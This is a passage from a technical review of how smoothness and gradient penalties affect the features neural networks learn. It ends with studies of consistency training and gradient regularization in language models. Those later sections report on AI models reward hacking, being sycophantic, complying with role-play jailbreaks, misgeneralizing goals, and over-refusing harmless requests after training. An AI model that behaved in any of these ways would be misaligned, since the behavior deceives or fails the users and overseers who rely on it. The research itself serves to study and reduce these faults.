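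Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a distance without any such mismatch is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier. Given such a distance, you could keep one example of each class and label any new image by finding the closest example. This standard is demanding because all images of a class must be closer to each other than to any image of another class. Excluding meaningful changes from the budget is easier, though it may leave the network sensitive to some harmless ones.

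### Inputs that only the network recognizes

A model metamer is an artificial input that produces nearly the same activations in a chosen layer as a natural image or sound. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) made metamers by starting from noise and applying the inversion procedure described earlier. Every later layer also responds in nearly the same way to both inputs, so the network gives the metamer the same label as the original.

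People sorted these images into 16 categories. For ten standard vision networks, people recognized fewer metamers when the matched layer was later, and their accuracy was near chance for the last layers. Many of these images looked like noise. Networks trained without labels and networks trained on images that discourage reliance on texture had the same problem.

Adversarial training made metamers easier to recognize in all five vision networks first tested. Training with random perturbations of the same size did not have this benefit. But late-layer metamers remained harder to recognize than natural images, and greater robustness didn't reliably help. Across 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation between robustness and recognizability was 0.31, which was not statistically significant. Two modified networks with similar robustness also differed greatly in how recognizable their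 metamers were. The benefit of adversarial training therefore doesn't seem to come simply from reduced sensitivity.

Other networks also recognized the metamers of adversarially trained networks more easily, which suggests that the training removes invariances specific to individual networks. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) supports this by showing that late-layer metamers became recognizable when they had to match several networks at once.

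These results are compatible with those on MNIST because the two tests use different inputs. Metamers can be very far from the original image, while the altered digits stay close to their originals. Adversarial training can stop a network from classifying noise as a dog and still make it insensitive to a faint stroke that turns a 3 into an 8.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, also found that robust networks accept a narrower range of strange inputs. They adjusted random noise until a network assigned it to a class with over 90% confidence, then measured how many dimensions the resulting images spanned. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the images spanned about 3,060 of 3,072 dimensions, compared with about 10 for real images of a class. Across 18 networks, the number fell as robustness rose, but it stayed far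 too high even in the most robust ones. The high number is probably due in part to the random starting images, which already vary in every direction.

Other tests give mixed results. In *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025), Tausani, Muratore and colleagues searched for images that differ as much as possible from a reference image but keep one output unit's response similar. When they maximized the difference in pixels, people recognized the images from an adversarially trained network more easily than those from an ordinary one. This advantage shrank when they maximized the difference in a deep layer instead.

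Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, gradually changed one ImageNet photograph into another, moving mainly in directions that barely affected the network's confidence in the original class. An ordinary ResNet-50 still confidently classified an image as a goose when it looked like a terrier. With adversarially trained networks, the final images resembled their targets somewhat less closely. The researchers also measured average confidence in the original class over blends of the original photograph and two of these final images. Adversarial training raised this average from 0.56 to 0.83 in the ResNet-50, a sign of greater insensitivity, but lowered it from 0.68 to 0.59 in a vision transformer.

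### Is the budget at fault?

One reply is that robustness causes no conflict if the perturbation budget is small enough. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the smallest per-pixel distance between training images of different classes. It was 0.737 on MNIST and 0.212 on CIFAR-10, more than twice the usual budgets of 0.1 and 0.031. They also proved that if classes are at least 2r apart, assigning each input to the closest class gives perfect accuracy under any perturbation up to r.

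The result shows that accuracy and robustness are compatible on the images in these datasets, but it doesn't cover altered images that people would relabel. At a budget of 0.3, the training images don't conflict, because twice 0.3 is less than 0.737. But people relabeled about a fifth of the automatically altered digits at that budget, and the classifier in the proof would keep the original label for all of them. At Tramèr and colleagues' larger budget of 0.4, even the training images conflict, because the closest pair is less than 0.8 apart.

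Standard budgets can also be too large for some photographs. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained a CIFAR-10 network that was 73.71% accurate under AutoAttack with the usual budget of 8/255. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 then labeled the 2,629 attacked images that the network got wrong. From these labels, the researchers judged that 727 of the images no longer clearly showed the original class. For 39% of the 727, the network and most of the human raters chose the same wrong class.

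They estimate that people would be about 90% accurate on the full set of attacked images. The estimate assumes that people would correctly label every image the network got right, and it is based on only three human raters, who also made some mistakes on the unaltered images. If the estimate is roughly right, training a network to keep the original label on all attacked images would make it less sensitive than people to some real changes of class.

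Some researchers have therefore tried to change the training target or the distance. Addepalli, Jain and Sriramanan (2022), in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, train with larger perturbation budgets, such as 16/255 on CIFAR-10, but try to match the label that a person would give the perturbed image. They report better robustness than earlier methods at large and standard budgets. Accuracy under attack isn't enough to evaluate this approach if the original label counts as correct even when people would choose another.

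*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) replaces the pixel norm with LPIPS, a distance that compares how a trained network responds to two images. It reports that limiting this distance closely approximates the set of changes that people cannot see. But LPIPS depends on the trained network's activations, so if that network ignores changes that matter, LPIPS could miss some of them too. Adversarial training would then teach the new network to ignore them.

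## Does penalizing gradients with respect to the weights also change features?

The penalties discussed so far limit how much a network's output or loss responds to changes in its input. Other methods limit how much the loss responds to changes in the network's weights. Engineers use these methods mainly to improve accuracy on new data, though a later section covers their use against reward hacking. They can also lower input sensitivity, but only indirectly. The best evidence that they change features suggests a mechanism other than reduced input sensitivity.

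### Penalties on the weight gradient

A weight gradient is the derivative of a network's output or loss with respect to its weights. Zhao, Zhang and Hu (2022), in *Penalizing Gradient Norm for Efficiently Improving Generalization in Deep Learning*, minimize

L + λ‖∇_θL‖

where θ stands for all the weights. The exact gradient of the second term involves the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, which is far too large to compute for a deep network. They approximate it as follows:

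1. Compute the loss's weight gradient g₁ at the current weights.
2. Move the weights a short distance r in the direction of g₁, which raises the loss.
3. Compute the gradient g₂ there.
4. Return to the original weights and update them with (1 − α)g₁ + αg₂, where α = λ/r.

On CIFAR-100, penalizing gradients with respect to the weights reduced a Wide ResNet's test error from 18.99% to 16.02%. Setting α to 1 gives an earlier method, sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which reached 16.53%.

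SAM resembles adversarial training, but it perturbs the weights instead of the image. It minimizes

max L(θ + δ) over all δ with ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ρ

For small ρ, this is approximately L + ρ‖∇_θL‖, for the same reason that adversarial training approximates an input-gradient penalty. The aim is to find a flat minimum, where the loss stays low when the weights change slightly.

Ordinary gradient descent already includes a weak penalty of this kind, as Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, show. With learning rate h and training loss E, each step moves the weights in a straight line by −h∇E, whereas the path of steepest descent curves as the gradient changes. The straight step omits a term of about (h²/2)H∇E, where H is the Hessian. Gradient descent therefore stays closer to the steepest path on a slightly different loss:

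E + (h/4)‖∇E‖²

For example, if E = θ²/2 and h = 0.1, one step multiplies θ by 0.9. Following the exact path for the same time multiplies θ by 0.9048 on the original loss and by 0.9003 on the modified one.

Barrett and Dherin derive this for moderate learning rates and training on the full dataset. Most training uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples. *Implicit regularisation in stochastic gradient descent* (2023) finds that each SGD step has the same kind of penalty, applied to the gradient of that batch's loss. Averaged over batches, the squared length of the batch gradient equals the squared length of the full gradient plus the variance between batches. The penalty therefore also discourages solutions where the gradient differs between batches.

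Under squared loss, the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is zero wherever a network fits every label exactly. In the linear example with a loud shortcut, the weights (1, 0) fit every label using only the core feature, so no penalty on this gradient, however strong, would make that solution worse than another. But penalizing the gradient of the output with respect to the input made the model rely mostly on the shortcut at λ = 1. When a network has many exact solutions, a weight-gradient penalty can still affect which one training reaches.

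### The link through the first layer

Weight gradients and input gradients are related because the first layer multiplies the input by a weight matrix. Write the network as f(x) = g(Wx), where W is that matrix, and let d be the gradient of g at Wx. The chain rule gives

∇ₓf = Wᵀd and ∇_W f = dxᵀ

The length of dxᵀ is ‖d‖‖x‖, and W can stretch d by at most its largest singular value ‖W‖₂, so

‖∇ₓf‖ ≤ ‖W‖₂ ‖∇_W f‖ / ‖x‖

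In the toy bird network, W has 3 and 4 on its diagonal, and g adds the first hidden value to the positive part of the second. For a waterbird on water, x is (1, 1) and d is (1, 1), so the output's weight gradient has length 2. The bound on the input gradient's length is 4 × 2/√2, or about 5.66, and the actual length is 5.

The bound is loose when d points in a direction that W barely stretches. Suppose two hidden units both compute 100x₁ and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The output doesn't depend on the input, but the bound on its input gradient is 200. A small weight gradient also doesn't ensure low input sensitivity if ‖W‖₂ is large or the input is close to zero, as in a nearly black image.

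Ma and Ying (2021), in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks*, use this bound to connect flat minima with input sensitivity. They consider networks that fit every label exactly under squared loss. The sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues, a standard measure of sharpness, then equals the average of ‖∇_θf‖² over the training data. This gives

average ‖∇ₓf‖² ≤ (‖W‖₂² / smallest ‖x‖²) × sharpness

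They also trained a fully connected network on Fashion-MNIST and a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with various learning rates and batch sizes. The sizes of the output's gradients with respect to the weights and the inputs were strongly correlated, and both tended to be smaller with large learning rates and small batches. Dherin and colleagues likewise argue that flatness penalties and the implicit penalty in gradient descent keep geometric complexity low.

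However, a flat minimum need not favor any particular feature. Take a network with one hidden unit, f = a(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂), and data in which the bird feature is y and the background feature is 3y. For any exact fit, the sharpness is

10a² + 1/a²

which doesn't depend on how the network divides its reliance between bird and background. It could use only the bird, with an input gradient of length 1, or only the background, with one of length 1/3, and be equally flat. The difference in input sensitivity comes entirely from ‖W‖₂, so the preference for large-scale features requires some limit on the first layer's weights as well as flatness.

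### Flatness without a change in function

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) raises a more basic objection to flatness. Multiplying a ReLU layer's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves the network's function unchanged. For example, the toy network's background term max(0, 4x₂) equals both 2 × max(0, 2x₂) and 0.01 × max(0, 400x₂). For a waterbird on water, the output's gradient with respect to the term's incoming and outgoing weights has length 2.83 in the first version and 400 in the second. Dinh and colleagues prove that, with one hidden layer, such rescaling can make almost any minimum arbitrarily sharp.

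In their simplest experiment, Barrett and Dherin trained the model f(x) = abx on one data point. Larger learning rates led to flatter solutions with smaller values of a² + b², but every exact solution has the same product ab and so computes the same function.

The first-layer bound still holds despite the objection, because rescaling the first layer changes ‖W‖₂ and ‖∇_W f‖ by reciprocal factors, so their product stays the same. Ma and Ying also reply that flatness may be sufficient for good generalization even though it isn't necessary.

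Other researchers changed the flatness measure so that such rescaling would not affect it. *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) proposes one such measure, and Zhao and colleagues mention Adaptive SAM, which is unaffected by one specific kind of rescaling. But *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) points out that rescaling individual neurons can still change some of the revised measures, and describes the general problem as unsolved.

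The objection shows that sharpness is a poor measure for comparing finished networks. Penalizing sharpness during training could still change what a network learns, and whether it does has to be tested by experiment.

### How SAM helps a network learn harder features

In *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Enhances Feature Quality via Balanced Learning*, Springer, Nagarajan and Raghunathan (2024) compared SAM with SGD on four datasets, each with two labeled features. To test how well each network represented each feature, they used linear readouts on data in which the two features were unrelated. They called the feature with the lower error under SGD the easy one. The table shows the readouts' average errors over four training runs.

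| Dataset | Easy feature: SGD | Easy feature: SAM | Hard feature: SGD | Hard feature: SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 10.9% | 8.7% | 20.9% | 15.1% |
| Waterbirds | 11.7% | 7.8% | 21.8% | 19.7% |
| Digit with CIFAR photograph | 0.1% | 0.1% | 12.7% | 10.2% |
| Digit with clothing picture | 5.8% | 0.3% | 11.6% | 10.5% |

SAM improved the representation of the hard feature in every dataset, although the improvement on Waterbirds was about the size of the variation between runs. The hard feature was the background in Waterbirds and gender in CelebA, which are the usual shortcuts in those datasets, so SAM made the shortcut easier to recover as well as the core feature. This may help someone who later retrains the last layer on balanced data, but it doesn't show that the original network relied less on the shortcut.

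To find the cause, Springer and colleagues built a toy task in which a straight-line feature and a spiral feature each predicted the label perfectly. The network computed each feature separately and combined them with two final weights, v_easy and v_hard. SGD learned the spiral poorly, while a version of SAM that perturbed only the two final weights learned it well.

In this version, SAM temporarily weakens whichever feature contributes most before computing the update. For example, suppose the final weights are 4 and 1, and on some example the easy feature has a value of 1 and the hard feature 0.2, both favoring the correct label. The score is 4.2, so the example is nearly fitted and has little influence on training. With ρ = 2, SAM's perturbation changes the weights to about 2.04 and 0.61, which lowers the score to 2.16. This has two effects:

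- The example's influence on the update increases sevenfold, so the network continues to learn from it even though the easy feature already classifies it correctly.
- The ratio of the hard feature's weight to the easy one's rises from 0.25 to 0.30, so the update improves the hard feature relatively more.

Springer and colleagues added the two effects to SGD separately, and each helped the network learn the spiral. Adding both matched SAM's performance. On CelebA and Waterbirds, full SAM also spread influence more evenly across examples. SAM's mechanism depends on how well the network has already learned each feature, whereas an input-sensitivity penalty favors features with a large scale.

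### Fewer dimensions, but not necessarily fewer features

In *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Leads to Low-Rank Features*, Andriushchenko, Bahri and colleagues (2023) report a result that seems to contradict this. They measured a layer's feature rank, the number of principal components needed to account for 99% of the variation in its activations. In ImageNet vision transformers, SAM reduced this rank at every depth they measured. Halfway through one large model, it fell from 387 to 250. In an image network without attention, however, the rank rose at one depth, from 301 to 477.

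In a small ReLU network trained to imitate another network with three hidden units, SAM reduced the rank from 19 to 4, using a threshold of 99.99% of the variation. At the strongest setting, only 10 of the 100 hidden units ever responded to a training example. This happens because each update under the first-order SAM penalty includes a term that lowers the input to every active unit, so units that aren't needed to fit the data tend to switch off. Weight decay works differently, since the weights grew as SAM got stronger.

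The lower rank doesn't explain SAM's better accuracy. In matching photographs with captions, SAM reduced the two retrieval errors by 4.7 and 3.0 percentage points. Forcing the last layer to have a low rank lowered one error from 23.3% to 22.7% and raised the other from 22.2% to 22.9%.

Lower rank also does not mean that a network represents fewer useful features. Several units can carry the same information, and Lampinen and colleagues found that a feature can matter even when it accounts for little of a layer's variation. SAM could therefore remove redundant dimensions and still improve the representation of a hard feature.

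### Muon and the order of learning

Muon, the optimizer used for the Lipschitz-constrained transformers described earlier, controls the size of each weight update more directly. It splits a layer's averaged gradient into separate directions, each with a singular value, and sets every nonzero singular value to approximately 1. If two singular values are 10 and 0.1, gradient descent changes the weights 100 times as much in the first direction as in the second, while Muon changes them about equally in both directions.

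*Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Muon* (2026) notes that such an update with step size η changes a layer's output by at most η times the length of its input. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) proves that Muon also bounds each layer's spectral norm. If weight decay shrinks the weights by a factor of 1 − ηλ before each step, and each layer's spectral norm starts below 1/λ, it stays below 1/λ, apart from approximation error. With λ = 0.1, each layer can stretch distances up to tenfold, so a ten-layer network could still have a Lipschitz bound of 10¹⁰. The paper accordingly does not treat the bound on the spectral norm as a tight guarantee of robustness.

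Muon's clearest effect on features is to change the order in which a network learns them. Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2025) prove in *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization* that, in linear models, gradient descent learns the dominant directions in the data first, while a simplified Muon learns all directions at the same rate until each is fitted. When a shortcut is the dominant direction, Muon should therefore learn the core feature sooner than gradient descent does.

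One experiment used images that stacked a digit on a CIFAR photograph. The digit agreed with the label 95% of the time, and the photograph always did. Muon had higher worst-group accuracy than SGD throughout training. It also did better after the last layer was retrained on balanced data, so the optimizer changed what the network represented as well as what it relied on. This advantage over SGD isn't specific to Muon. Adam, a common optimizer that adjusts the step size for each weight separately, eventually performed about as well as Muon. It also matched Muon on CelebA after longer training and beat it on MultiNLI, a sentence-comparison task where negation words are a shortcut. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) also finds that Adam learns richer features than SGD and relies less on spurious ones.

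Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, show that equal learning rates can also favor the shortcut. Like Jacobsen and colleagues, they added a label-revealing pixel to each MNIST digit, then tested networks on images where the digit and the pixel disagreed. The SGD-trained network followed the digit more often, while the Muon-trained network followed the pixel more often. When they made the pixel brighter, the result reversed and the Muon-trained network did better on the digits.

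Brightness sets the shortcut's scale here, so the reversal fits the linear theory. SGD is biased toward large-scale features, which helps when the shortcut is faint and hurts when it is bright. Muon weakens this bias in both cases.

Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* that vision networks trained with Muon had the highest average accuracy on corrupted ImageNet images, and that their frozen features matched or beat those of Adam and SGD in all eight transfer tests. In a vision transformer, the average effective rank, an entropy-based count of the dimensions in use, was 6.88 with Muon, 3.39 with SGD and 1.86 with Adam. SAM also produced useful features while lowering a related measure of rank, so neither a high nor a low rank is a reliable sign of good features. Muon also produced a larger gap between the correct class's logit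 and the highest other logit, but larger logits alone can widen that gap without making a network more robust.

Muon's effect also depends on batch size. Jacobs and Burkholz (2026), in *From Parallel to Sequential*, attribute this to the noise in small-batch gradients. Without noise, a simplified Muon update keeps only the sign of the gradient in each direction, so gradients of 0.1 and 0.01 have the same effect. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1, the signs average about 0.08 and 0.008, which restores the tenfold difference. Small-batch Muon can therefore learn dominant features first, as gradient descent does.

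In experiments with a vision transformer on ImageNet, smaller batches led to lower effective rank. The effect was slight in a 162-million-parameter language model, where quadrupling the batch size raised the total effective rank by about 0.6%. Repeating the digit-and-pixel test at several batch sizes would show whether the noise from small batches also changes which cue a Muon-trained network follows.

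## Does a smoothness penalty change what agents and language models pursue?

A smoothness penalty could change the goal that an agent or language model pursues. It could also leave the goal unchanged and improve outputs in the situations the penalty covers, or it could keep the model producing outputs that the reward scores accurately during training. Experiments on language models, mostly from 2025 and 2026, give some support for the last two effects. No published experiment seems to have tested whether penalizing input sensitivity changes how often agents misgeneralize their goals.

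### The missing test

Two experiments came close, because they reduced agents' sensitivity while training them on CoinRun. Asadulaev, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2019), in *Conditioning of Reinforcement Learning Agents and its Policy Regularization Application*, added a penalty to PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They compared the policy's output π for a state s with its output for a slightly disturbed copy:

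J = ‖π(s) − π(s + δ)‖ / ‖δ‖

The penalty is zero when J is between 1 and 20 and grows with the squared distance outside that range, so it discourages both very low and very high sensitivity. After training on 500 levels, the penalized agents succeeded more often on unseen levels in all four set-ups. The smallest improvement was from 19.2% to 20% and the largest was from 18.5% to 30.5%, with only one training run each. But the coin stayed at the end of the level, so seeking the coin and running to the end would have earned the same reward. The agents also failed on roughly two thirds or more of the unseen levels, which makes them poor subjects for a test that requires competence.

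In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020) calculated how far any perturbation within a per-pixel budget could change the probability of each action, then trained the agent on an upper bound for the resulting loss. On unseen CoinRun levels, their robust agent earned an average reward of 6.66, compared with 6.65 for an ordinary agent. Under an attack of 5/255 per pixel, the robust agent earned 6.67 and the ordinary agent 3.36. The training clearly reduced sensitivity, but these levels also had the coin in its usual place, so the results don't show whether the training changed the agent's goal.

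A direct test could work as follows:

1. Train several agents at each of a range of penalty strengths, including zero, on levels with the coin at the end.
2. Compare agents that complete ordinary unseen levels about equally often, so that a loss of skill doesn't look like a change of goal.
3. Move the coin, and count separately how often each agent takes it, runs past it to the end, or fails to do either.
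4. Repeat the test with a larger coin or a fainter wall, to see whether the effect depends on feature scale.

The theory gives little reason to expect the penalty to help. An agent that seeks the coin has to change its actions when the coin moves, while one that always heads right can ignore the coin. Both get full reward in training, and both have to respond to obstacles. If a penalty on sensitivity affects which behavior the agent learns, it should therefore favor heading right.

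Brown and Young's mazes would allow a more precise test because a program draws the objects, so a researcher can calculate exactly how much a change of shape or color alters the image. The researcher could then check whether a penalty shifts agents' preferences toward the feature that alters the image more. Brown and Young also found that preferences learned in a first stage of training persisted through a second stage with a different goal object. Adding a penalty only in the second stage would show whether it weakens or preserves an earlier goal.

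The remedies researchers have tested work by changing which levels the agent sees. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that placing the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of training levels was enough for an agent to find it anywhere in new ones. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used methods that select levels with high regret, the gap between the best possible return and the agent's own. An agent that pursues a proxy goal has high regret on levels where the proxy and the true goal conflict, so these methods can make such levels more common in training. They reduced goal misgeneralization compared with random levels, though they didn't always find the best policy. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent that generalized correctly had kept learning, without rewards, on levels where the coin had been moved. All three approaches expose the agent to levels where the two goals conflict, which a smoothness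 penalty does not do.

### Which cues robust agents follow

Research on Atari games shows that adversarial training changes which parts of the screen affect an agent's actions. In *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies*, Korkmaz (2021) blanked out one pixel at a time. When this changed the agent's action, Korkmaz recorded how much lower the agent's estimate of future reward was for the new action than for the original one.

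In RoadRunner, the ordinary agent was most vulnerable to changes in a part of the screen it could never visit, while the adversarially trained agent was most vulnerable along a column elsewhere. In BankHeist, the two agents had similar patterns of vulnerability, and the ordinary agent's lay on the fuel gauge. Korkmaz concludes that adversarial training removes sensitivity to some non-robust features and creates sensitivity to others.

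The smallest perturbations that changed the robust agents' actions also had lower spatial frequencies, so they varied more gradually across the screen. This fits the theory that penalties favor large-scale features. But the pixel maps don't show what goal an agent is pursuing, because it might respond to a pixel that shows a target, an obstacle or something irrelevant that happened to affect training.

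Other studies found that adversarially trained agents keep some of the weaknesses of ordinary ones. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs* (2021), a perturbation made for an ordinary agent in one game reduced an adversarially trained agent's performance in a different game by 65.9%. *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that non-robust features persisted after adversarial training, but in different places on the screen. *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (2023) reports that adversarially trained agents coped worse than ordinary ones with a wide range of natural changes to the environment. Adversarial training therefore changed which features the agents relied on, and not always for the better, but none of these studies tested which of two possible goals an agent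 was pursuing.

A penalty can also target only the input changes that a person has judged irrelevant. *Robust Visual Domain Randomization for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) penalized agents for acting differently when only the visual appearance of a scene changed. In a small grid world, the penalized agents took the same path in different visual versions 100% of the time, compared with 86% for agents trained on varied appearances without the penalty.

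### Training language models to ignore chosen cues

Consistency training applies the same idea to language models. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) used it against two problems. A sycophantic model agrees with a user's mistaken opinion. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to fulfill a harmful request it would normally refuse, for example by asking it to play a role.

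Both versions of the method start with a clean prompt and a "wrapped" copy that contains an irrelevant cue, such as the user's preference for a wrong answer. Chua and colleagues introduced the output version, which trains the model to give the wrapped prompt the same response it gave the clean one.

The activation version instead minimizes the average squared distance between the model's hidden activations on the two prompts. It covers every layer, but only the tokens that both prompts share at the end. The activations on the clean prompt come from the original model and stay fixed during training.

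To test whether matching activations could work, Irpan and colleagues copied the clean activations into a small model while it processed the wrapped prompt. The model then avoided sycophancy on 86% of questions, up from 49%. When they copied the activations at only one layer, it avoided sycophancy on 65%.

The table shows results for two of the five trained models. Sycophancy and jailbreaks were targeted in separate training runs. The harmless requests in the last column resemble jailbreaks in style.

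| Model and training | Avoids sycophancy | Jailbreaks that succeed | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, original | 67.8% | 76.4% | 97.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B, output version | 79.5% | 11.0% | 89.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B, activation version | 80.1% | 56.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, original | 86.0% | 67.8% | 98.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, output version | 89.2% | 2.9% | 73.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, activation version | 86.7% | 52.2% | 95.2% |

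The two versions did about equally well against sycophancy, with little effect on general knowledge. The output version did much better against jailbreaks, but it also made Gemini refuse many more harmless requests. Gemini may have learned to treat jailbreak-like wording as a sign of danger rather than to ignore it, since a model that ignored the wording would have kept answering those requests. The wording would then still affect its answers, but by making it refuse rather than comply. The training data would encourage this because they included only requests that Gemini refused when the jailbreak wording was removed. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless requests would reduce the problem.

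The sycophancy scores have a different weakness, because a model that chooses the wrong answer a user suggested would sometimes have made that mistake anyway. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) therefore subtracts the rate at which the model gives that answer without the suggestion. The difference better measures how much the model relies on the suggestion.

In one sycophancy experiment, the output version taught the model to respond the same way to clean and wrapped prompts, but it increased the distance between the model's activations on the two. A model can therefore rely less on a cue while its hidden activations still differ depending on whether the prompt contains that cue.

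### How this differs from a uniform penalty

A uniform sensitivity penalty discourages a network from responding to small changes in every direction, including some that should affect the answer. Consistency training discourages responses only to changes that people choose, but these can be as large as adding a long role-playing story. It resembles the method of Ross and colleagues, in which people mark the parts of an image that a network should ignore. When the chosen change is adding a user's opinion, consistency training does not directly train the model to ignore the question itself.

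This makes consistency training better suited to removing a known shortcut, but it relies on people to judge which changes are irrelevant and to make sure the model behaves well on the clean prompts. Irpan and colleagues filtered their jailbreak data for this reason. They also warn that models might learn to ignore too much, a form of excessive invariance.

*Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) lists sycophancy, jailbreaks and persona drift (a gradual change in the character a model presents) as the uses of consistency training so far. All three concern how a model responds to prompts, so they don't test whether the training would change the goal an agent pursues over many steps.

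### When the clean answer is already bad

In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested what happens when the original behavior is bad. They trained open models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters to show one of four faults, then applied seven kinds of consistency training. The table shows the average percentage-point change in how often the fault appeared for the two kinds that Irpan and colleagues used. Each figure comes from 20 runs on models with up to 20 billion parameters.

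| Fault | Output version | Activation version |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | −48.5 | −55.2 |
| Emergent misalignment | −17.5 | −17.2 |
| Sycophancy | +10.0 | +18.8 |
| Shortcut in restaurant reviews | −13.2 | +9.5 |

Emergent misalignment is broad misbehavior that follows training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as risky financial advice. In the restaurant reviews, a mention of "ambiance" predicted the rating during training, and the researchers reversed this relationship in testing. Of the four tests, this one is the most similar to the tests on image shortcuts, and neither version of the penalty had a reliable effect on it. The increase in sycophancy was statistically reliable only for the activation version.

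Africa and Mani attribute the difference between their results and those of Irpan and colleagues to the starting models. Their sycophancy models were often sycophantic even on clean prompts, so consistency training reinforced the sycophancy. They suggest more generally that consistency training strengthens stable behaviors and weakens erratic ones. In support of this, the training responses generated by a small and a large model differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy.

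Some of the benefit may not come from consistency. In a control experiment, the researchers trained models on their own most likely answers, without comparing prompts or selecting among answers. This reduced reward hacking in 70% of runs, by an average of 7.1 percentage points. This effect probably doesn't fully explain the much larger reductions in the table. But those reductions were in behavior that the researchers had recently trained into the models, so they don't show what would happen to a goal that a model had acquired in ordinary training.

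### From flat optima to accurate rewards

Penalties can also be added to the training that shapes a language model's behavior. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict which ones they prefer. The language model (the policy) then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. These scores are a proxy for what people want, and reward hacking happens when the policy finds answers that the reward model overrates. The usual safeguard is a KL penalty, which grows as the policy's answer probabilities move away from those of the starting model.

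Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, try to keep the policy where the proxy is accurate, even if that is far from the starting model. They maximize

J − γ‖∇_φJ‖²

where J is the average proxy reward, φ stands for the policy's weights and γ sets the strength of the penalty. This penalizes a weight gradient. It doesn't directly limit how much the policy's answers change when the prompt changes.

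The argument for the penalty has three steps:

1. Penalizing the gradient favors flat maxima, where small changes to the weights barely lower the average reward.
2. Small changes to the weights lead to small changes in the answers, so at a flat maximum, similar answers should usually get similar proxy rewards.
3. If the true reward is smooth, similar answers deserve similar rewards. A proxy that gives two similar answers very different rewards must therefore be wrong about them.

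For the third step, they assume that the true reward has Lipschitz constant L, so two answers a distance δ apart can differ in true reward by at most Lδ. Suppose the proxy's rewards differ by more than K, where K is larger than Lδ. If the policy produces such a pair with probability P, then the proxy's loss at predicting people's preferences exceeds that of the true reward by at least

2(σ(K) − σ(Lδ))²P

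where σ converts a difference in reward into the probability that people prefer one answer. For example, let L be 1, δ be 0.1 and K be 2. The true reward then implies a preference of at most 52.5%, but the proxy implies one of more than 88%. If a tenth of the policy's pairs are like this, the excess loss is at least 0.025.

Under this bound, sharp differences in score between similar answers prove that the proxy is wrong, but a proxy without them can still be wrong. For example, a reward model that gave every confident-sounding answer the same high score would be perfectly flat across those answers. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't ruled out flat but wrong regions and that the penalty could cause reward hacking if the proxy has them, though they didn't observe this in their experiments.

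The proof of the second step also assumes that answers vary continuously and that the policy adds Gaussian noise to an average answer. Language models choose discrete tokens, so the theory motivates the method but doesn't guarantee that it works for them.

A gradient can also be small because the policy almost always gives the same answer, whether or not that answer is good. Suppose a policy chooses between two answers whose rewards differ by 1, and gives one of them probability p. The gradient of the average reward with respect to the difference between their logits is p(1 − p), which falls from 0.25 at p = 0.5 to about 0.01 at p = 0.99. But in Ackermann and colleagues' experiments with a language-model judge, the gradient grew when reward hacking began, so the increase was a useful warning sign there.

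### Results against reward hacking

Like Zhao and colleagues, the researchers approximate the penalty by computing a second gradient at slightly shifted weights, reusing the same sampled answers. In one experiment, the penalty lengthened each policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, but generating the answers took 7.4 seconds, so the total time hardly changed.

They compared the method against a KL penalty and against no regularization on Qwen 2.5 models. The figures for the reward model are win rates against reference answers to general instructions. The other figures are accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems.

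| Source of reward | Model size | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 0.5 billion | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| Reward model | 1.5 billion | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| Reward model | 3 billion | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| Fixed rules | 0.5 billion | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Fixed rules | 1.5 billion | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Language-model judge | 0.5 billion | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
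| Language-model judge | 1.5 billion | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

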